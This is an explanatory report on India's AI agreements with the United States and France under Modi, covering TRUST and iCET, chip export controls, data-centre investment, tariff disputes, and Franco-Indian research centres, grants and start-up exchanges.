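# Narendra Modi's AI partnerships with the United States and France

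## The agreements with Washington and Paris, and how binding they are

Narendra Modi has been prime minister of India since 2014. Since 2023 his government has included artificial intelligence (AI) in its agreements with the United States and France. The American agreements deal mostly with chips, data centres and the investment behind them. The French agreements focus more on joint research and shared principles for governing AI. Modi reached the American agreements with two presidents from opposing parties, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and all the French ones with Emmanuel Macron.

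The agreements with Washington began with the US–India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). In February 2025, Trump and Modi replaced it with TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". India and France have a long-term plan for their whole relationship, the Horizon 2047 Roadmap, and have since added a declaration on AI and a roadmap for innovation to it.

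| Date | Partner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | United States | Biden and Modi announced iCET |
| 31 January 2023 | United States | The two national security advisers led the first iCET meeting, in Washington |
| 13–14 July 2023 | France | Modi and Macron adopted the Horizon 2047 Roadmap |
| 12 February 2025 | France | Modi and Macron issued the India–France AI Declaration, the day after they co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris |
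| 13 February 2025 | United States | Trump and Modi launched TRUST, within a wider framework called COMPACT |
| 17 February 2026 | France | Modi and Macron raised relations to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership" |
| 14 June 2026 | France | Modi and Macron adopted the Innovation Roadmap 2030, in Nice |

Biden and Modi announced iCET in May 2022, but officials first met under it in January 2023, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Accounts that give either year as its start are therefore defensible. In November 2026, in the latest step on the American side, India joined a multi-country pact on minerals, chip design and energy for AI, the Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reported.

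### From iCET to TRUST

iCET belonged to the two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan in Washington and Ajit Doval in New Delhi. A national security adviser answers to the head of government and can call in several ministries at once. That is useful for technology, since export licences, research grants and defence contracts sit in different departments. At the first meeting the heads of NASA and the US National Science Foundation joined officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments. India brought its principal scientific adviser, the chairman of its space agency and the head of its defence research organisation. Between meetings, the two national security councils had the job of chasing the ministries.

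In the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023), from Modi's state visit that June, Modi and Biden welcomed several specialised groups: a Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls (the rules on which technology a country's firms may sell abroad, and to whom), a coordination mechanism for quantum technology and two task forces on telecommunications. Civilian AI had no group of its own, but it received a $2 million grant programme, shared with quantum technology, and a paragraph on risks and responsible use.

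The timetable slipped early. Officials at the first meeting expected to hold the second in New Delhi later in 2023, but by September Biden and Modi were planning the next annual review for early 2024, according to their joint statement (govinfo, 2023). The deputy advisers met in December 2023. Sullivan and Doval did not hold the second full meeting until June 2024 (White House, *Joint Fact Sheet*, 2024).

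Rudra Chaudhuri, who directed the New Delhi research centre Carnegie India, talked to officials and executives from both countries in early 2025. In *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?* (2025), he judged that iCET had done best in semiconductors, defence, space and the talks on export controls, and less well in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology.

TRUST is the main technology item in COMPACT ("Catalyzing Opportunities for Military Partnership, Accelerated Commerce & Technology"), a much larger package that also covers arms sales, trade and energy. In the *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025), published in full on narendramodi.in, Trump and Modi also set a goal of $500 billion in yearly trade by 2030 and planned the first part of a trade agreement for the autumn of 2025. Chaudhuri found that the White House was treating the trade agreement and changes to India's nuclear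 liability law as the test of everything else. Insiders told him that technology talks could go on in parallel, but that those issues would "ultimately shade all else". An AI project could therefore stall over trade or nuclear liability.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TRUST "essentially a rebranded iCET". That is fair as far as the technologies go, since both cover AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology, defence and space. But the emphasis changed. Biden's officials opened their account of iCET with democratic values and human rights, and its AI items concerned standards and research. Trump and Modi made AI infrastructure "a central pillar" and promised a roadmap for building American-made systems in India by the end of 2025. They also set deadlines, and Chaudhuri counted five promises of delivery "this year" across the whole statement. He also noticed that American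 officials no longer mentioned China when making the case for the partnership. Under Biden, rivalry with China had given officials a reason to put extra work into helping India.

For some time it was unclear who ran TRUST. Trump and Modi named nobody in their joint statement, and on technology they set up nothing like iCET's standing groups. In April 2025 Chaudhuri could find no public sign that the national security advisers would keep the job. He had heard talk of passing it to their deputies, which he thought would be a mistake because the advisers' involvement shows the two bureaucracies that their leaders care. The next month India's deputy national security adviser, Pavan Kapoor, and its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, went to Washington for a business roundtable on TRUST hosted by the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF 2025). Kapoor's attendance is consistent with the talk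 about deputies but doesn't confirm it.

By May 2026 the national security advisers seem to have been in charge again. The Indian news agency ANI reported, in The Tribune's *US State Secy Rubio meets NSA Doval*, that they jointly oversee TRUST. The American adviser is now Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state. He and Doval discussed TRUST in New Delhi on 24 May, according to the Indian foreign ministry. The US Embassy's post about the meeting, as quoted by ANI, covered counterterrorism and the Indo-Pacific but did not mention TRUST. One social media post is weak evidence of a problem, but in October the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit* (2026) reported that a team from the US National Security Council would probably come to "revive tech ties", which suggests that the cooperation was not going well.

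### How the French track works

France and India have no equivalent of iCET. Their cooperation moves forward when the leaders visit each other. After a visit, the governments publish a joint statement and a numbered list of outcomes, and ministries and research agencies take up the items that fall to them. The lists count even minor items as outcomes. The Embassy of India, Paris (2025), listed ten for Modi's visit of February 2025, with the AI Declaration first and the launch of a logo second.

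Officials also meet regularly between visits. Doval holds a Strategic Dialogue with Macron's diplomatic adviser, Emmanuel Bonne, and so works on both tracks. The dialogue reached its 38th round in January 2026, according to the *India-France Bilateral Brief* of the Embassy of India, Paris. Senior foreign ministry officials met in April, and a joint committee on science and technology sets the broad areas of research. The "Special Global Strategic Partnership" of February 2026 mainly raises the relationship's diplomatic rank, but it did add one mechanism for the relationship as a whole, an annual dialogue in which the foreign ministers review progress on the partnership and on Horizon 2047.

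Horizon 2047 runs to the centenary of Indian independence and of diplomatic relations between India and France, and covers far more than technology. The February 2025 joint statement, published on the Indian prime minister's official website (PMIndia, 2025), puts its paragraph on AI under "Security and Sovereignty", along with submarines, space and counterterrorism.

The two governments agreed on a body for AI alone, the Joint AI Working Group, only in June 2026. Its remit is still a little vague. The list of outcomes from Nice (PMIndia, 2026) describes it as "focused on AI governance", while the official note on the leaders' talks (PMIndia, 2026) ties it to expanding cooperation on AI in general.

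The February 2025 visit very probably produced no separate AI roadmap, although the joint statement says that Modi and Macron "launched an India-France Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence". The list of outcomes from the Embassy of India, Paris, includes the "Declaration" but no AI roadmap, as do the two governments' reviews of their AI work in February and June 2026. The Declaration is certainly a text of its own, since ANI reported in The Tribune that both leaders signed it and ETV Bharat quoted from it by title. The likeliest explanation is that the joint statement uses "Roadmap" as a loose name for the Declaration. Panwar (2025), in a commentary for the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, also writes of an "India–France AI Roadmap", directly after a sentence that cites the Declaration.

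### What Modi says he wants

In his short posts about France, Modi writes more about standing than about AI. After the talks in Mumbai on 17 February 2026, he wrote in a post that PMIndia (2026) reproduces: "Ours is a partnership for global stability and progress." He called two new Indo-French centres, one for AI in health and one for digital science, "examples of futuristic India-France cooperation". He also placed relations with France in a European context, calling 2026 "a turning point in the relations between India and Europe" because of India's trade agreement with the European Union.

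In Nice four months later, Modi emphasized supply, writing that a new Economic Security Dialogue would "ensure stronger supply chains in critical minerals and technology". He also announced that India and France had decided to elevate their ties to a Special Global Strategic Partnership, which they had already done in February.

Modi has sounded confident about the technology itself. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he argued that, historically, work does not disappear because of technology, according to a report in *The Hindu* that Panwar cites.

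Modi's joint statements with Biden and Trump set out the aims of the American partnership most clearly. In 2023 he and Biden affirmed that technology would "play the defining role in deepening our partnership", and the requests that follow are for more technology sharing, joint production, and lower barriers to American exports of high-performance computers and source code. In 2025 he and Trump told their governments to "redouble efforts to address export controls". The wording of these statements was negotiated, and one of the negotiators told Chaudhuri that nothing in the 2025 statement was easy. The statements are good evidence of what Modi was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of which reasons mattered most to him.

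PMIndia's *India-France Innovation Roadmap 2030* (2026) uses different language from the American agreements. It refers to "strategic autonomy" and commits both governments to "securing their technological sovereignty". Together, the texts suggest that India wants American technology on easier terms but also wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. These aims can coexist, though filling a data centre with American processors does much more for India's access to American technology than for its independence from any one supplier.

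### Political promises and how to grade them

These AI joint statements, declarations and roadmaps are political commitments, not treaties. A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law, so breaking it is a legal wrong. If one government drops a promise made in these AI texts, the other can complain or withhold something in another negotiation, but it has no legal claim.

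India and France write binding texts on some subjects, but they chose a less binding form for AI. During Macron's visit in February 2026, they signed an amendment to their tax treaty but only a "Joint Declaration of Intent" for a centre on digital sciences. Their list of outcomes in Nice included a General Security Agreement on classified information, a subject on which governments usually want firm obligations.

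The clauses all have the same legal status, but their wording can distinguish serious promises from polite ones. They fall roughly into four grades, based on how easily an outsider could tell that the governments had failed to keep them.

The least binding kind of commitment is a shared principle. In the AI Declaration, as quoted by ETV Bharat, India and France agreed to try to ensure that "norms and standards governing their use reflect democratic values". The clause gives no one a specific task or deadline, and it is hard to think of an event that would clearly breach it.

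In the Innovation Roadmap 2030, the two governments say they "will encourage cooperation between regulators, standards bodies, and technical experts" on rules for AI that vary with the risk. One can at least ask whether the regulators have met, but a single meeting would probably satisfy the clause. Some clauses in the roadmap are weaker still. For example, a planned exchange for start-ups "could provide" access to laboratories.

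In February 2025, Trump and Modi committed to put forward the AI Infrastructure Roadmap "by the end of the year", with "milestones and future actions". The deadline makes this commitment much firmer than an undated one, because anyone could check on 1 January 2026 whether the document existed. But they promised only a paper on the obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting data centres, not a data centre or a shipment of chips.

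A funded institution is the highest grade of commitment. Sullivan and Doval's June 2024 fact sheet mentions "unlocking a combined $90+ million" from the two governments over five years for a US-India Global Challenges Institute, or roughly $18 million a year. Outsiders can therefore check who is meant to pay, who should receive the money, how much and over what period. But the fact sheet does not itself release any money, because Congress has to approve American spending. The White House's list of fields for the institute includes semiconductors, agriculture and health but does not name AI, though it might fall under "other critical and emerging technologies". The $2 million programme of 2023 did have AI in its title.

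A promise can also appear among the outcomes of several visits as it moves towards a firmer commitment. The centre for digital sciences was the subject of a letter of intent in February 2025 and of the declaration of intent in February 2026. In June 2026 it was listed again, as the "establishment" of a centre. Adding up the outcomes of each visit would therefore count it three times.

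## Computing power: American chips and data centres in India, and what France offers

The firmest AI promise in TRUST was the AI Infrastructure Roadmap, which Trump and Modi wanted by the end of 2025. It was to cover the constraints on financing, building, powering and connecting "U.S.-origin" AI infrastructure in India. In practice, that means data centres that run on American processors, mostly for American cloud companies. In the same passage of the joint statement on narendramodi.in, the two leaders promised cooperation on "access to compute and processors for AI", but gave no date. "Compute" means the processors, data centres and electricity that AI models need.

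### The AI Infrastructure Roadmap

The two governments do not seem to have published the roadmap, either by the deadline or in the eleven months since. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, in *US - India TRUST Initiative*, calls it a flagship element of TRUST and says that milestones "were expected by end 2025", but lists no milestones and names no document. IMPRI, a New Delhi think tank, found no budgets, progress dashboards or official reviews for TRUST as a whole. Officials may have an unpublished draft, but that would be of little use to a bank or power company deciding whether to invest.

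The closest thing to a public draft of the roadmap came from outside government. On 10 April 2025, Carnegie India brought together officials from both countries, executives and lawyers to discuss what it should contain. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), published twelve days later, sets out the group's proposals.

AI data centres are difficult to finance because their owners buy the processors up front and these go out of date within a few years, which makes them poor collateral. The group wanted India to simplify its financial requirements for data centres, and wanted Indian public banks to help pay for high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It also hoped for money from the US Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests abroad.

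The obstacles to building are mostly land and permits. The group proposed a single office to clear data centres and energy projects. Whether or not India has set one up, a typical data centre there can still need 30 to 40 separate approvals, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven*, an October 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

The group complained of poor power distribution, a narrow mix of energy sources and caps on the use of green energy. It suggested special zones with stable transmission, American natural gas for Indian buyers, and incentives for the state-owned manufacturer Bharat Heavy Electricals to build transformers, which were in short supply. It thought small nuclear reactors were unrealistic in the near term because they cost too much and take six or seven years to build.

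Generation has since grown quickly. India installed a record 50 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it wasted 11% of its solar output because the grid could not carry it, Rhodium Group found. Data centres also need power at night, when solar panels produce none. India most needs transmission lines and steady supply, and an agreement with Washington can provide only limited help with either.

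Data centres need undersea cables to serve customers abroad. The Carnegie group worried about damage to cables in the Indo-Pacific but made no specific proposal for protecting them. In February 2025, India said it intended to invest in maintaining, repairing and financing cables in the Indian Ocean. In September 2026, the US and Indian governments took the modest step of bringing officials and companies together for an "Undersea Cables Workshop", which Outlook India's *US, India Join Hands To Secure Undersea Cables* (2026) described as an extension of TRUST.

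### Export controls

Trump and Modi did not include the supply of processors among their four constraints, although an AI data centre is useless without them. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, so the US government can use export controls to decide who gets them. Under iCET, Biden and Modi had supported lower barriers to exports of high-performance computers and source code. But in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, his officials issued a rule that tightened export controls.

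The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies, including France, could buy American AI chips freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy almost none. India was in tier two, where national caps applied. An executive from an American chip company told the Carnegie meeting that India would soon exceed its cap of 50,000 GPUs. Because the cap limited total computing performance, it allowed fewer of the faster chips, and only roughly 17,000 of the newest.

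A data centre of one gigawatt, a size that the largest companies now plan for, shows how tight this was. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Cooling and other overheads bring that to around 2 kilowatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the site would hold about 500,000 GPUs:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW per GPU = 500,000 GPUs

The cap of 17,000 would have filled 3.4% of it. Even 50,000 GPUs would have filled only a tenth.

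Companies that Washington had vetted could exceed the national cap, but American cloud companies among them could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one tier-two country. One that wanted 1 GW in India would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide.

Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The rule stayed on the books until November 2026, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and noted that it had never enforced the rule. The Carnegie group had asked only for a revision, so India got more than the group had hoped for. But the department dropped the rule for every country, so it would be a stretch to credit TRUST.

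The rules now in force date from 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. The department also restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. India is not one of the five countries and belongs to none of the three groups, so most chips for Indian data centres should need no licence.

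The exception depends on who rents the chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This could matter a good deal in India, because Rhodium Group warned three weeks before the rule took effect that Chinese AI developers short of processors would be keen to rent the country's spare capacity. Data centres now have to check who owns their customers. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the licence list, and the department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. India's access to American chips is better than under Biden's rule, but no agreement guarantees it.

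### Tariffs, trade talks and Pax Silica

The two governments were in a dispute over tariffs during the months when they were supposed to be writing the roadmap. The United States put a 10% tariff on Indian goods in April 2025 and added another 15% on 7 August (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India*, 2026). Trump then added a 25% penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil, which took the total to 50%. The dispute may well be why the roadmap stalled, and its timing fits the warning Chaudhuri heard from insiders that trade would overshadow everything else.

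The two governments agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal on 6 February 2026. Washington promised to cut its tariff rate from 50% to 18%, and Trump removed the oil penalty on condition that India stop buying Russian oil, according to DGA Group's *U.S. and India Announce Framework for Interim Trade Agreement* (2026). In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two governments say they "will significantly increase trade in technology products, including Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)", but they give no quantity or date. India's promise to end import licensing that delays American computing and telecoms equipment may matter more in practice, because it would remove a specific obstacle.

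In the same statement, India also "intends to purchase" $500 billion of American goods over five years. These include energy, aircraft, precious metals and coking coal as well as technology, with no separate figure for chips. Devdiscourse's *India-US joint statement remains basis for interim trade agreement* (2026) reported that a White House fact sheet then changed "intends" to "committed", and that the White House revised it after this caused controversy in India. The Indian government's copy, in the Press Information Bureau's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), also has "intends".

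Ten months later the deal is still unsigned. In June 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said "the last one or 2 per cent" was unfinished, as quoted in IANS's *India-US Trade Deal Nears as AI, Defence Ties Strengthen* (2026). But changes in US tariffs after February had led to further negotiations, according to The New Indian Express's *Productive discussion with USTR Greer on early conclusion of trade deal* (2026).

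In late November, American trade officials proposed new tariffs of up to 25% on Indian goods over alleged excess manufacturing capacity, which India denies. They indicated they could cap the rate at 17% if India reached a deal. American negotiators visited India from 30 November to 2 December and left without an agreement, though the Indian commerce ministry called the talks "positive and forward-looking" (The New Indian Express, *India, US hold positive discussions on trade pact amid fresh tariff concerns*, 2026). An American trade team also had AI and data security on its agenda in November, but an Indian official told Business Standard that those talks were not part of the formal trade negotiations (*AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda*, 2026).

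Cooperation on supply chains has gone more smoothly. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and semiconductor supply chains. At the group's second summit, in Washington that June, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, announced $50 million for PaxPass, a platform that checks cargo and assesses risk so that AI goods can move faster between trusted countries. He also announced a training scheme with Stanford University, as ANI's *US-India AI Partnership* (2026) reported. PaxPass could speed up chip deliveries to India, but it does not entitle India to any chips.

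The San Francisco Declaration, the multi-country pact that India joined in November, continues this work. It covers AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported that the pact's members want to rely less on concentrated markets. China dominates several of those markets, including rare earth processing.

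Indian and American officials said in June 2026 that they were moving from policy frameworks to concrete projects, according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026). That somewhat overstated their progress on computing power. In September the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told reporters that the two countries were still trying to "build that AI stack together", according to INDIA New England News' *US Calls India an ‘Extraordinary Opportunity’ for AI Cooperation* (2026). The "stack" is everything from chips and data centres up to models and applications.

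### What American companies are building

American companies have announced very large investments, and the table lists the main ones. Most of the figures are from Stocktwits' *Big Tech’s AI Gold Rush Heads East*, and the one for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, is from Lokmat Times' *India emerging as credible alternative for digital infrastructure partnerships*.

| Company | Announced | Sum | Purpose |
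|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | May 2023 | $12.7 billion | Cloud infrastructure |
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion | AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion | Mainly cloud and AI infrastructure, to 2029 |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion | All its businesses in India |

Adding up the column would be misleading, because Amazon's $35 billion also covers its other businesses in India and may include some of the earlier $12.7 billion. National totals are even less certain. Roy (2026) reported in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* that in February 2026 India was hoping for as much as $200 billion over the next few years. By October, Rhodium Group had counted more than $300 billion in commitments over the previous year. Companies can scale back these pledges.

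It is not clear that TRUST led to any of the four investments. Amazon Web Services announced its plan almost two years before TRUST existed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced theirs while most Indian exports faced a 50% American tariff and before the roadmap had appeared, so they were evidently not waiting for lower tariffs or for the roadmap.

The companies also had other reasons to build in India. Rhodium Group ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest of the world's major data-centre hubs to build in, after Shanghai. According to ORF America's *Why the Hyperscale Data Center Boom Requires U.S.-India Collaboration*, Indian law requires companies to store certain kinds of data in the country, and several states compete for data centres by offering concessions on land, power and finance. Rhodium gives most weight to such state concessions and to a 20-year tax holiday. But the Indian government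 announced the tax holiday only in February 2026, so it cannot explain the announcements in the table unless the companies expected it.

A weaker argument for TRUST is that, by naming AI infrastructure as a shared goal, Trump and Modi may have reassured companies that Washington would allow the chip exports. The end of the diffusion rule probably reassured them more.

### Does American infrastructure make India dependent?

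Critics object that data centres full of American equipment give India less control over its own computing. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.), a collection of essays on the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, discusses the tension between the wave of data-centre pledges and India's ambition for sovereignty over compute. The owner of a data centre has to keep buying new processors, and Washington can restrict those sales at any time. India could also come to depend on American models. Lutnick suggested that partner countries could develop leading companies of their own in parts of the stack, but "the frontier models are clearly American models". Rhodium Group concludes that a country that hosts foreign compute and uses foreign models cannot stay neutral between the United States and China, whatever its government says.

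Trump gave the critics another example in November 2026, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) asked whether the tax could hit $160 billion of planned investment in India. In February 2025 he had promised to help American companies build this kind of infrastructure there. He has only threatened the tax so far, but the threat shows how little protection a joint statement gives.

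Defenders of the investments reply that India could not soon build this capacity by itself. It had only 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity in mid-2025, according to S&P Global. A forecast that Lokmat Times covered that November put demand at 6.5 to 8.3 GW by 2028, against a supply of 4.8 GW. Indian conglomerates such as Reliance, Adani and Tata have pledged billions of dollars of their own, DW reported, but India does not yet manufacture advanced AI processors. Working with a different foreign partner would not necessarily end India's reliance on American chips. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agreement by the Emirati company G42 to deploy an AI supercomputer in India. The supercomputer's chips come from Cerebras, an American company.

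The weak point in this reply is demand within India. Rhodium Group found that much of the computing power already available to Indian users sits idle, even at subsidised rates, so the new data centres will mainly serve customers abroad. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of shortage, but the forecast probably covered data centres of every kind, including ordinary cloud services and storage, and was written with investors in mind. For AI in particular, India currently seems to lack paying users more than chips.

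The buildings, power lines and trained engineers will stay in India whatever the US government does, and they would be useful with processors from any supplier. But the American processors will need replacing within a few years. Rhodium expects local opposition to grow if the data centres use land, water and power without bringing the jobs that state governments promised.

### What France offers

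In the India–France AI Declaration, Modi and Macron said much less about computing. They offered industrial partnerships on components and "computing capacities", without naming a sum, a site, a supplier or a date. No Indo-French data centre or chip project seems to have resulted from the clause by late 2026. The AI projects that the two governments name are mostly research centres.

French companies could help India build and run supercomputers, but they too buy their advanced AI chips from American suppliers. In 2018, seven years before the declaration, the French company Atos agreed to build supercomputers for India's national programme, though the machines run on American processors. France also competes with India for investment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, much of it from foreign investors and for data centres.

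## Joint research: institutes, grants and language models

France has few AI chips to offer India, so most of the two governments' AI promises to each other are about research. The largest joint AI research programme with a published budget seems to be a call for projects worth at most €3 million, and some of the best-known projects have no published budget.

### The Inria centre

The planned Indo-French centre for digital sciences shows how slowly a French commitment can become an institution. Its partners are Inria, France's national research institute for computing, and India's Department of Science and Technology (DST), which funds research.

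Their declaration of intent of February 2026, like the letter of intent they had signed a year earlier, records what the two sides want to do and leaves the terms for later. Officials described it in grander terms. In the joint statement published by PMIndia, Modi and Macron welcomed an "announcement on the opening" of the centre, and Modi posted about its "launch". Inria's notice, listed in a March newsletter from the French Institute in India (2026), was headed "Creation of a Franco-Indian Binational Centre".

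The June entry for the centre's "establishment" may not record a new agreement, because narendramodi.in's *List of outcomes* (2026) includes both agreements and announcements without distinguishing them. *India-France Cooperation in Science and Technology* (2026), a July brief from the Embassy of India in Paris, names two research documents that the countries signed in June, and neither concerns Inria. For the centre, it cites only the letter of 2025 and the declaration of February 2026. The Innovation Roadmap 2030, from the same visit, does not mention Inria, and Inria is not a party to any of the 19 institutional agreements in its annex. The two sides may have signed an agreement on the centre in June, but more likely they announced the same centre again.

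The centre is supposed to be in India. Neither government seems to have published a city, a budget, a director or an opening date, and there is no public sign that anyone works there yet.

DST and Inria do already pay for joint research through an older programme. The Indian side of it is run by CEFIPRA, a research-funding body that the two governments set up in New Delhi in the 1980s. CEFIPRA's *Joint Call for Proposals 2025/26* (2025) invited projects in AI, cybersecurity and digital health. Each side offers up to €15,000 per project per year for three years, so a project can receive at most €90,000:

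2 sides × €15,000 × 3 years = €90,000

On the Indian side, this covers travel, small expenses and some junior researchers. It is enough to keep two existing teams in contact. A centre with its own staff could take on longer projects, which is the best argument for building one.

### AI in health

The centre for AI in health is further along. Macron and India's health minister, J. P. Nadda, inaugurated it on 18 February 2026 on the New Delhi campus of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), according to Sorbonne University's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Global Health*. AIIMS, a large public hospital and medical school, leads the centre with Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute, which studies neurological disease.

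The health centre's planned work includes cancer screening and digital health, according to a May newsletter from the French Institute in India (2026). The Paris Brain Institute also mentions a summer school in New Delhi in 2027 and advice to governments on brain health. The July brief from the Embassy of India, Paris, describes the centre's leadership and aims but gives no budget, staff numbers or research projects. Still, the health centre needs less to get started than the Inria centre, because AIIMS already has the buildings, doctors and patients.

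On 19 February 2026, the French Health Data Hub and the Indian Council of Medical Research began a pilot of an Indian system for sharing health data with patients' consent. They proposed a first study on heart attacks, in which researchers would compare patients of Narayana Health, an Indian hospital group, with those in a French registry called e-Must, and use AI to analyse risk factors and care. The two governments say in the Innovation Roadmap 2030 that they want to build consent-based systems that other sectors and countries could also use. It will be hard to judge whether this is feasible until the heart attack study has produced results.

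### The call for AI and mathematics

The joint call for projects in AI and applied mathematics has the most detailed public terms of any of these promises. It began in January 2024, when DST and France's National Research Agency (ANR) signed a memorandum and chose two subjects, hydrogen and applied mathematics for AI. They dealt with hydrogen first.

Modi and Macron can take little credit for speeding up the AI call. When they asked for its "early finalization" in their February 2026 joint statement, the agencies were nearly ready. DST had announced the call on 29 January in its *India-France call for proposals in Applied Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it opened on 19 February, the last day of Macron's visit.

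ANR's *French Indian call for joint research and innovation project proposals* (2026) limits each country's funding to €1.5 million. French teams can request up to €300,000 per project, with a suggested minimum of €200,000. Indian teams can receive up to 15 million rupees, or about €150,000 at the exchange rate in CEFIPRA's call. A project can receive up to about €450,000 over three years, five times the maximum under the older Inria programme.

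The French budget limits the number of projects:

€1,500,000 ÷ €300,000 = 5 projects

€1,500,000 ÷ €200,000 = 7.5 projects

There is enough money for five to seven French teams if they ask for the suggested amounts. The agencies may choose fewer. DST reported that the agencies received 37 proposals for the hydrogen call and funded three.

The call has four themes: the mathematical foundations of AI, optimisation, "safe, trustworthy and reliable AI", and the use of AI with partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and fluids. All four are closer to theory than to products. The safety theme includes methods for explaining a system's answers, measuring how uncertain it is, and keeping it reliable when someone feeds it misleading data. This is one of the few places where a promise about trustworthy AI comes with research money.

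Applications closed on 20 April, according to ANR's *Franco-Indian call for proposals in Applied Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agencies planned to name the winners around September and to let projects start from December. No list of winners seems to be public yet.

### Start-ups and students

The start-up exchange is the promise the governments have most clearly kept. In February 2025 they agreed that Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, would host ten Indian companies. The companies began a four-month programme there that May, run with the business school HEC Paris, according to the bilateral brief from the Embassy of India, Paris. India's electronics and IT ministry then discussed two more groups. The second group of ten presented their companies at Station F on 24 June 2026.

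Modi and Macron had announced "an additional 10" start-ups ten days earlier. They may have meant the group that was about to present, or a third group. The embassy does not report whether any of the companies found investors or customers in France, which would be a better measure of success than attendance.

The Innovation Roadmap 2030 covers research more broadly, but little of its annex concerns AI. Only one of the annex's 19 agreements names AI as a subject, an "expression of interest" between the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Gandhinagar and the French ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar. Another involves the Indian company CYRAN AI and the engine maker Safran. Six are student exchanges with IIT Madras, two of them renewals. These links may well be useful to the universities, but they are weak evidence that "trusted AI" is a central pillar of the partnership.

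The roadmap, published by PMIndia, repeats France's aim of hosting 30,000 Indian students by 2030, up from about 10,000 now. Meeting it would require growth of around 32% a year for four years. France has started preparatory classes for students who do not speak French, and offers a five-year visa to Indians who have studied there for at least one semester at master's level. The two governments also intend to expand their 2018 agreement on recognising each other's qualifications to cover more subjects and make it easier to supervise doctoral students jointly.

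This may not help AI research much, because most Indian students who go to France study business management, according to the embassy. A smaller target for doctoral students in computing and mathematics would help more directly.

### Open language models

In their AI Declaration of February 2025, India and France also promised research partnerships on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models should be "open and freely reusable" and support "our linguistic diversity", according to the text quoted in Lokmat Times' *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"* (2025).

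Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and much of the text online is in English. Models therefore tend to be weaker in languages with less written material. This is a problem in India, whose constitution recognises 22 languages, because a public service that uses a chatbot may work well in English and badly in Santali. The problem is smaller in France because there is plenty of text in French, but French governments have long worried about the dominance of English.

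Openness also matters to both governments because anyone can download an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. A hospital or state government can then keep using it even if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws its service. In the Declaration, the two governments link free and open resources to avoiding concentration of the technology.

One objection is that India and France share the aim but not the languages, and a good French model does little for Tamil speakers. Commercial models have also improved in the larger Indian languages, which weakens the case for a new public model in Hindi more than for one in a language with few speakers online. The two countries could probably gain more by sharing methods, software and tests than by training one model together.

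India and France probably have no joint language model yet. The leaders' February 2026 statement, the Innovation Roadmap 2030 and the embassy's science brief do not mention one. In February, Modi and Macron affirmed only the general principle of "democratizing AI resources through openness".

The joint call does not list language models or Indian languages among its topics either. The closest topic is "frugal AI", which means learning from limited data, computing power or energy. It is relevant to smaller languages because they have too little data. A grant of €450,000 could pay a team to adapt an existing open model to one of these languages, but not to train a large, competitive model from scratch.

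### The social effects of AI

The Declaration's promise to support academic research on the social consequences of AI has produced even fewer visible results. The closest follow-up is a chair in "AI, Innovation and Culture" at Université Paris-Saclay, which the governments agreed on in June 2026. The Indian Council for Cultural Relations (ICCR), a government body for cultural diplomacy, sponsors it. Such chairs usually bring a visiting professor from India, so this one will probably support one person's teaching and research.

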